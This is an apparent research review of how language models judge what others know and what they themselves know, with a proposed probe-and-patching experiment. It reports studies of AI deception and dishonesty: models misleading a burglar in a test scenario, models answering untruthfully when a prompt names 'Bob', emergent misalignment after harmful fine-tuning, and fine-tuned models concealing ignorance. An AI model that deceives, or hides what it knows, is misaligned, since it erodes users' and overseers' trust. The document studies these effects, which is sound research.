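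When Li and colleagues told the models to take the tests as a weak student would, most accuracy scores changed by around a percentage point or less. GPT-4o's score on the medical exam, for example, rose from 95.2% to 96.0%. The researchers call this a curse of knowledge, because the models can't set aside the answers they know.

But a model that fails to act like a weak student may still know what weak students get wrong. Most of Zhang's role-playing models likewise recognised what their characters couldn't know, even though they revealed that knowledge when playing them. The instructions in the exam study also included little description of weak students and no examples of their mistakes. Asking a model which wrong answer a weak student would choose would test its view of students more directly than asking it to act like one.

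Telling models to rate the questions from a student's point of view helped in some cases and hurt in others. Averaging each model's ratings across the different instructions raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. The researchers attribute this to random errors cancelling out rather than to a better understanding of students.

### "I believe" and "Mary believes"

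A model's knowledge can interfere even when the text states what someone believes. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested this with KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and fact. In one type of question, a user states a belief, such as that the Peace of Westphalia dates from 1658, then asks, "Do I believe that the Peace of Westphalia dates from 1658?" The correct answer is yes, although the treaty dates from 1648.

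"I" here is the user, not the model, so this question is about someone else's mind. Other questions are about what James or Mary believes. When the belief was false, the models correctly confirmed that the user held it 54.4% of the time, compared with about 80.7% for James or Mary.

Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) describes the 2025 journal version, which covers 24 models and splits them by release date, using GPT-4o's release in May 2024 as the dividing point.

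| Models | User's false beliefs confirmed | Another person's false beliefs confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-4o | 52.5% | 79% |
| GPT-4o and later | 62.6% | 95% |

GPT-4o confirmed 98.2% of the user's true beliefs but only 64.4% of the false ones. DeepSeek R1 confirmed over 90% of the true beliefs but only 14.4% of the false ones. R1 and Claude 3.7, another model tested, date from early 2025, so these figures may not describe current models.

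The right answer doesn't depend on whether the belief is true, so the models' stored knowledge must have affected their replies. But simple projection doesn't explain the pattern, because a model that read its own knowledge into everyone should have had as much trouble with Mary as with the user. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports that one of the benchmark's authors thinks models lack a good mental model of their users.

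The models may instead have been correcting the user. Chat training encourages models to point out users' mistakes, but Mary isn't in the conversation to be corrected. People also use "I believe" to make a cautious claim. Someone who says "I believe the meeting is at three" is usually talking about the meeting, and if it's actually at four, a helpful reply would say so. A model that answers "no" to the question about the treaty may be replying to the claim about the date.

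Researchers could separate these possibilities by asking the model what the user would write if a quiz asked for the date. If the model predicted 1648, it would be attributing its own knowledge to the user. If it predicted 1658 but still answered "no" to the original question, it would be tracking the user's belief and just correcting it.

The wording of a story about other people can also push a model's answer towards or away from the truth. In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 stories in which Anna moves Sean's book from a box to a basket, and Sean either sees this or doesn't. GPT-3 leaned towards the basket, where the book really was, when the last sentence began "Sean goes to get the book from the", and towards the box when it began "Sean thinks the book is in the". The wording had this effect on top of the effect of what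 Sean had seen.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) found that people have the same bias towards false beliefs after "thinks". Of the 41 open models it tested, only 34% were sensitive to what the character had been in a position to know. Writers may tend to use "thinks" when someone is wrong, so the word could be a clue that the belief is false. "Mary believes" may be a similar clue, which would make Mary's false beliefs easier for a model to accept than the user's. If so, part of the gap between Mary and the user comes from patterns in language rather than from how the model represents either of them.

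### Playing someone with different beliefs

A model playing Charles Darwin has to say things it has learned are false. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied whether this changes what the model itself represents as true. They trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, then used them on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B as the models played ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras.

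The main test compared false claims that the character would probably have accepted with false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. For example, Darwin would probably have accepted that a substance called the luminiferous aether transmits light.

When the prompt described the character, Llama answered every question about its identity in character, but the truth signal hardly changed. Giving the model up to 32 biographical questions and answers, or training it on 300 answers in the character's voice, also hardly changed the signal. *Open Character Training* changed it more. Researchers using this method write a short account of a character's voice and outlook, train the model to prefer answers that fit it, and then train the model further on descriptions of itself that it wrote in character.

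The researchers also studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave badly well beyond that topic. The table shows results for Llama. The shift is on a scale where 0 is the average reading for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. For the other two columns, the researchers put a false claim in the model's own turn, then either challenged the claim or asked a question whose answer depended on it.

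| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because its shift is for different claims, which deny historical atrocities or endorse the people who committed them. But the first two rows use the same kind of claim, and they show that two models can both speak convincingly as Darwin while differing greatly in how far they stand by his beliefs.

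The truth signal did respond to the role in one way. False claims the character would have accepted scored higher, relative to their scores before the role-play, than false claims the character would have rejected. This held for all 15 characters under both prompting and training on answers. But the accepted claims still scored much lower than claims that were true both then and now. After training on answers in character, they averaged 0.43, compared with 0.86 for the true claims, and little of that 0.43 came from the training. Old scientific theories may just sound plausible, and the researchers acknowledge that their probes might partly track plausibility instead of truth.

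Ordinary role-play therefore resembles the first stage of Goldman's simulation, in which people imagine having someone else's beliefs without adopting them. Another probe, trained to separate claims the character would have accepted from claims they would have rejected, used a direction almost unrelated to the truth direction. So Llama seems able to represent what Darwin would accept separately from what is true. When models misjudge users or students, it is therefore less likely to be because the models can't represent a view they don't share.

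A stable truth signal shows only that the model hasn't adopted the character's beliefs. The model's own knowledge can still enter what the character says, and Zhang's characters who translated Spanish they couldn't understand are evidence that it often does.

Open Character Training partly breaks down the separation in the first direction. It also made Llama deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often. If models use what they represent as true to estimate what other people believe, a model trained this way should also expect strangers today to accept more of Darwin's mistakes. Sturgeon and colleagues tested only what the model said and represented in character, so their results can't show whether it does.

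## What a direct test of shared machinery requires

Most of the experiments described so far tested models on either themselves or others, but not both. Kim and colleagues tested both, before and after removing the effect of safety training from three small models. The models' average answers to five questions about themselves, such as whether they were conscious or had a soul, rose by about 2.1 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Their accuracy on three theory-of-mind tests did not change significantly. The ranges below come from the published standard errors.

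| Theory-of-mind test | Change in accuracy (points) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA | +2.4 | −5.0 to +9.7 |
| HI-ToM | −4.2 | −9.1 to +0.8 |
| SimpleToM | +0.8 | −2.4 to +3.9 |

These results don't show that theory of mind stayed the same, since they are compatible with a nine-point loss on HI-ToM. The questions about the self were also about consciousness, not knowledge. The models' ratings of chatbots in general rose by about as much (2.3 points), so the models may have been applying a general view of chatbots to themselves.

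Kim and colleagues also compared directions in the activations of one of the models, Llama-3-8B. They measured the angle between the direction for attributing minds and a safety direction, and the angle between the direction for theory of mind and the same safety direction. They didn't compare the mind-attribution and theory-of-mind directions with each other. In one layer, the measured angles were 122° and 77°, so the angle between the mind-attribution and theory-of-mind directions could be anything from 45° to 161°. They might overlap heavily or point in nearly opposite ways. The mind-attribution direction also came from questions about things like robots, animals and the ocean, not about the model itself.

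A more direct test would train a probe on what a character knows and test it on what the model knows, or the reverse. No published study appears to have done this. Zhu and colleagues trained probes for a character's belief and for the reader's view, but the reader's view isn't the model's stored knowledge. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), models answered hard problems untruthfully when the prompt named Bob, and probes trained on prompts naming Alice could still recover much of the truth on prompts naming Bob. But the names were cues for how to answer, and the probes were trained to detect the truth rather than what Alice or Bob knew.

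Neuroscientists already use this method on people. *Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015) describes how a classifier trained on brain activity in one context and tested in another can reveal information common to both. In *Default egocentrism*, a classifier trained on people's own social and political attitudes sorted the attitudes they attributed to someone else into three categories with 39.7% accuracy, a small but statistically significant improvement over the 36.2% expected by chance.

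### Matching the two kinds of ignorance

A fair test needs cases where a character lacks a fact and cases where the model lacks one, all worded almost identically. Suppose a model can recall the year of the Peace of Westphalia but not the year of the Treaty of Knäred. Each story is about one of these treaties. Maria, who has never heard of it, visits a museum with a plaque about it, and she either reads the year on the plaque or leaves before she gets to it. The story never gives the year, because then the model would know it too.

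| | The model can recall the year | The model can't recall the year |
|---|---|---|
| **Maria reads the plaque** | Both know | Only Maria knows |
| **Maria leaves first** | Only the model knows | Neither knows |

Each story ends with either "Does Maria know the year?" or "Do you know the year?" If all four combinations of whether Maria knows and whether the model knows are equally common, the two are unrelated. A probe that detected only the model's own recall would then have an AUC of 0.5 when predicting whether Maria knows.

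Researchers would first have to find out which years the model knows. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) compared questions that models could answer with questions they got wrong in all eight attempts. Before the models produced any words, probes separated the two groups with AUCs from 0.89 to 0.95. Question length alone gave AUCs of at most 0.58, and popularity alone at most 0.60. The task was easier than it would be in practice because the comparison left out questions that the models sometimes got right.

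"Unknown" questions can also be a mixture. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), models had declined to answer 68% to 92% of the questions in this group, so a probe trained on it could be detecting that a model is about to decline. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that mistakes made when a model recalled little formed a separate cluster inside the network, while mistakes caused by recalling the wrong fact looked much like right answers. The stories should reflect this difference, with Maria having no idea of the year in some and having read a misprint in others.

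*Metacognition and mentalizing are associated with distinct neural representations of decision uncertainty* (Jiang, Wang and Wan, 2022) matched the two tasks in a study of 28 people. Participants judged which way dots were moving and rated how uncertain they were. They also watched someone else's trials and estimated that person's uncertainty or chance of being wrong, based on how hard the dots were to judge and how long the person took. When observing, they saw the dots without the distracting movement, so they could tell how hard a trial was without feeling uncertain themselves.

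Participants' ratings predicted their own mistakes and other people's about equally well, with average AUCs between 0.67 and 0.71. After the researchers controlled for difficulty and response time, only participants' ratings of their own current decisions still predicted mistakes. This is good evidence that people have extra information about themselves. But the design couldn't test simulation, because the observers had no uncertainty of their own to use in estimating the other person's. A test on models should therefore also include stories that leave open whether Maria has learned the year.

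### Testing each probe on the other task

Researchers would train one probe on Maria's knowledge, using activations from the end of the questions about her, and another on the model's knowledge, using activations from the end of the questions about "you". They would then test each on the other set. Suppose the model's own probe predicts what the model knows with an AUC of 0.90, and Maria's probe predicts it with an AUC of 0.62. Maria's probe has recovered this share of the advantage over chance:

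$$\frac{0.62 - 0.5}{0.90 - 0.5} = 0.30$$

Researchers should repeat this at many layers, because the early stages could differ even if a later judgement is shared. The evidence about what Maria knows comes from the story, while the evidence about what the model knows comes from recall.

Stories in which only Maria or only the model knows the year allow a stricter check. If the model uses one procedure to assess the knowledge of whoever the question is about, a single probe should track Maria's knowledge when the question is about Maria and the model's when it is about "you". A probe that tracked Maria's knowledge in both cases would have detected only information about Maria.

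### How much overlap is a lot

Another measure is the cosine between the two probes' directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. As an illustration, take a model whose residual stream has 5,120 dimensions. The average size of the cosine between two random directions is about:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi \times 5120}} \approx 0.011$$

A cosine of 0.3 would be 27 times as large, so it would almost certainly not be due to chance. But only a small part of each direction would lie along the other. If Maria's direction has a length of 1, it splits into a part of length 0.3 along the model's direction and a part of length 0.954 at right angles to it:

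$$0.3^2 + 0.954^2 \approx 0.09 + 0.91 = 1$$

The model's direction therefore accounts for only 9% of the squared length of Maria's direction. Steering by one unit along Maria's direction would move the activations 0.3 units along the model's. Researchers could accurately report this as either a highly significant overlap or two mostly separate directions.

Random directions are also too weak a baseline. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so directions from two unrelated tasks may overlap more than random ones do. A better baseline would be the cosines between directions from several unrelated tasks.

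A low cosine doesn't show that two probes read different information, either. Suppose two numbers in the residual stream always rise and fall together. A probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second have a cosine of zero, but their predictions always agree. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), probes trained on a model's preferences in one persona worked on its preferences in others, even though the probes' directions were only weakly aligned.

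Experiments that change the activations can show the same mismatch. Steele and colleagues found eight directions that controlled beliefs the text stated outright and eight that controlled beliefs the model had to infer from what a character saw. The spaces spanned by the two sets overlapped much in only three dimensions, with cosines of 0.53 to 0.59. On average, about 12% of the squared length of a direction in one space lay within the other. Yet in models without chat training, each set controlled the other kind of belief 74% to 97% as well as it controlled its own. Anyone who compared only the angles would have greatly underestimated how much the two sets had in common.

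### Patching across the two tasks

Probes can also find information where it doesn't control the answer. In Steele and colleagues' work, a probe on a colour word classified it with perfect accuracy as either the colour Anna believed or the real one, although selection between the two happened in the model only later, at the end of the question.

The next step is to copy activations from questions about what the model knows into questions about what Maria knows, and the reverse. Suppose the model correctly answers "no" when asked whether it knows the year of the Treaty of Knäred. Researchers copy the activations from that question into the model as it processes a story where Maria has read the plaque, followed by the question "Does Maria know the year?" If the copied activations represent a lack of knowledge in a form that both tasks use, the answer should change from "yes" to "no".

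The answer about Maria would also change if the activations carried only the word "no". To rule this out, the question could be "Is Maria unaware of the year?", for which the correct answer is already "no". Copying the word would then leave the answer unchanged, while copying the lack of knowledge would change it to "yes".

Steele and colleagues also show one way to decide how large an effect has to be. They subtracted the effect of random directions, then divided the effect on the other task by the effect on the directions' own task. Before testing two more model families, they decided that a result below 30% would count as separation. The highest result in their main comparison between belief and reality was 16%. Without such a limit, defenders of either view could claim that an intermediate result supports them.

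The copied activations should also come from whatever the model uses to act on its own knowledge. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes that a self-report counts as introspection if the model produces it with some of the same computation it uses to make the decision. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues gave models a question with a false claim, such as that the capital of France is New York. Amplifying one of the competing answers inside the model changed its final choice in 67% to 85% of cases. It also changed the model's estimate of how strongly it represented that answer. The equivalent for ignorance would be a signal that affects both whether the model declines to answer and whether it says it knows.

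### Damaging one ability and measuring both

Researchers would then remove the directions the model uses to judge Maria's knowledge and measure how well it judges her knowledge and its own. They would do the same with the directions it uses to judge its own knowledge. The two tasks should be about equally hard before any directions are removed, and removing random directions should have little effect on either.

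To support a claim that one ability survived, the test needs enough questions. For two independent sets of answers that are each about 80% correct, estimating the difference to within three points with 95% confidence takes about:

$$n = 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 \times \left(\frac{1.96}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}370$$

questions in each set. Asking the same questions before and after the damage would reduce this number somewhat. Kim and colleagues' three theory-of-mind tests had 70, 200 and 400 questions, which each of the three models answered.

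If the damage comes from further training, the directions may move. After Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on harmful material, the cosine between its old and new truth directions was only about 0.58, so they trained new probes for the changed model. Otherwise, an old probe could stop working and make it look as if the model had lost an ability.

### Other explanations for overlap

Even if the probes transfer in both directions, they may be detecting something other than knowledge.

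| What both probes might detect | Control |
|---|---|
| Whether a statement is true | Use "Maria knows the year" and "Maria doesn't know the year" equally often, so that a true statement can mean either |
| How obscure the treaty is | Let the story determine what Maria knows, and test the model's knowledge on treaties where similar models differ |
| Words such as "know" | Train on one wording and test on others, such as "could say" or "is aware of" |
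| Whether the answer is "yes" or "no" | Reverse half the questions |
| Whether text belongs to the model | Keep every story and question in the user's turn, then replace "you" with another model |
| Whether any record differs from the facts | Add tasks with photographs, computer code and a notebook |
| How sure the model is of its judgement about Maria | Make the evidence equally clear whether or not she knows |

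Using questions on which models differ, as Ashuach and colleagues do, can control for difficulty when testing a probe but not when training one. A probe trained on such questions could predict whether one model knows the answer by detecting whether the other does and predicting the opposite.

Merely mentioning a word can change a model's activations. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how much more easily they could read the true answer than the false one from a model's activations, on a scale from −1 to 1. For Llama-3 70B, the median was 0.61 with no claim, 0.49 after "New York is a city" and 0.21 after the claim that New York was the answer. The mention alone produced nearly a third of the drop. Paraphrases can help rule out such effects. In one Qwen model, the directions that Steele and colleagues found with "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced".

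The test uses a notebook because a notebook can lack the year, just as a person can not know it. The outdated photographs in Sahin and colleagues' tasks match ignorance less closely because they still show something. Researchers could replace "Does Maria know the year?" with "Does Maria's notebook contain the year?" If a probe trained on the notebook questions predicted Maria's knowledge and the model's as well as probes trained on each of those did, the shared signal would represent whether a source contains a fact, rather than anything specific to minds.

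The last confound in the table appears in Jiang and colleagues' results. The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a brain area near the midline, tracked people's uncertainty about their own decisions. When they judged someone else, it tracked how unsure they were of their estimate, not how uncertain they thought the other person was. A model judging Maria may likewise be unsure whether she read the plaque. A probe for the model's own uncertainty could detect that uncertainty and appear to transfer to Maria's ignorance.

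### What each view predicts

Some of these views predict effects on the notebook task as well, so the table includes it.

| View | Do the probes transfer? | Effect of copying the model's ignorance into a question about Maria | Effect of copying Maria's ignorance into a question about the model | Effect of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One faculty for all minds | Yes, but not to the notebook | The model says Maria doesn't know | The model says it doesn't know | Both abilities suffer, but the notebook task survives |
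| One general-purpose process | Yes, including to the notebook | The model says Maria doesn't know | The model says it doesn't know | All three tasks suffer |
| A separate route to self-knowledge | Hardly | Little | Little | Either ability can survive without the other |
| Simulation | Mainly from the model to Maria, when the story leaves her knowledge open | The model is less likely to say Maria knows, when the story leaves this open | Little | Losing self-knowledge impairs judgements about Maria, but not the reverse |
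| One process with an ownership term | Yes, with a shift in average confidence | The model is less likely to say Maria knows | The model is less likely to say it knows | Both abilities suffer, but removing the ownership mark changes only the model's confidence in itself |

The row for a separate route covers both a monitoring mechanism and transparency. The entry on damage under simulation is Goldman's prediction, not Gordon's.

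Comparing the effects of copying activations in each direction is the best way to identify simulation, because the other views predict similar effects in both directions. But the copied activations must include what the model recalls, or its failure to recall it, and not only its final verdict about itself, because Gordon's version of simulation doesn't use that verdict to judge other people.

A successful patch is stronger evidence than a failed one, because a patch can fail if researchers choose the wrong layer or copy too little of the relevant activity. The result might also be mixed, with the probes transferring only in later layers, if the model collects evidence about Maria and itself separately but then makes both judgements in the same way. Carruthers could accept this, as long as the model has to interpret the evidence about itself.

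### Consequences for training

If a model uses the same components to judge others' knowledge and its own, training it on stories about what characters know could make it more honest about its own ignorance. Such stories are easy to produce because the writer decides what the characters know, whereas researchers have to test each new model to find out what it knows. Training a model to judge its own knowledge better might also help it judge what others know, as Liu and colleagues suggest, but making it overconfident might also lead it to overestimate what others know. Developers would then have to check how well a model judges its users' knowledge whenever they changed how it expresses confidence.

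If the model uses separate machinery to track its own knowledge, training on stories about Maria should do little to make it more honest about itself, and developers would need training examples based on what each model can recall. If the model simulates its users, teaching it new facts could make it assume that users know them too.

A model may also recognise its ignorance without expressing it. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) reports that training for a specialised field made models less honest about what they didn't know but left their internal self-knowledge intact. Adjusting a limited set of neurons restored their honesty without reducing performance in the field. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) found that models have separate representations of whether a mathematics problem can be solved and of what they will say about it. So even if training on stories improved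 a judgement that a model uses for both others' knowledge and its own, the model might not admit its ignorance more often.

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained three models to represent themselves and others more similarly. They used pairs of prompts about stealing something, in which the model recommends a room either to itself or to a burglar called Bob, and trained the models to have similar activations for both prompts in each pair. They then tested whether the models would direct Bob to the room with the cheaper object. The models did this in 74%, 100% and 100% of cases before training, and in 17%, 9% and 3% afterwards.

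The researchers also checked whether the models could still tell Bob's view from their own, using a story in which Bob and the model had seen the same object in different places. Accuracy stayed at 100% in two models and fell to 95% in the third. But this tests only a belief that the story makes clear. The researchers didn't report whether the models could still judge which of their own answers were likely to be wrong, or recognise that a user lacked a fact the models knew. If the two kinds of judgement share components, this training could make a model more likely to assume that its users know what it knows. Researchers could test this by running the museum stories before and after training and looking at those where the model knows the year but Maria doesn't.
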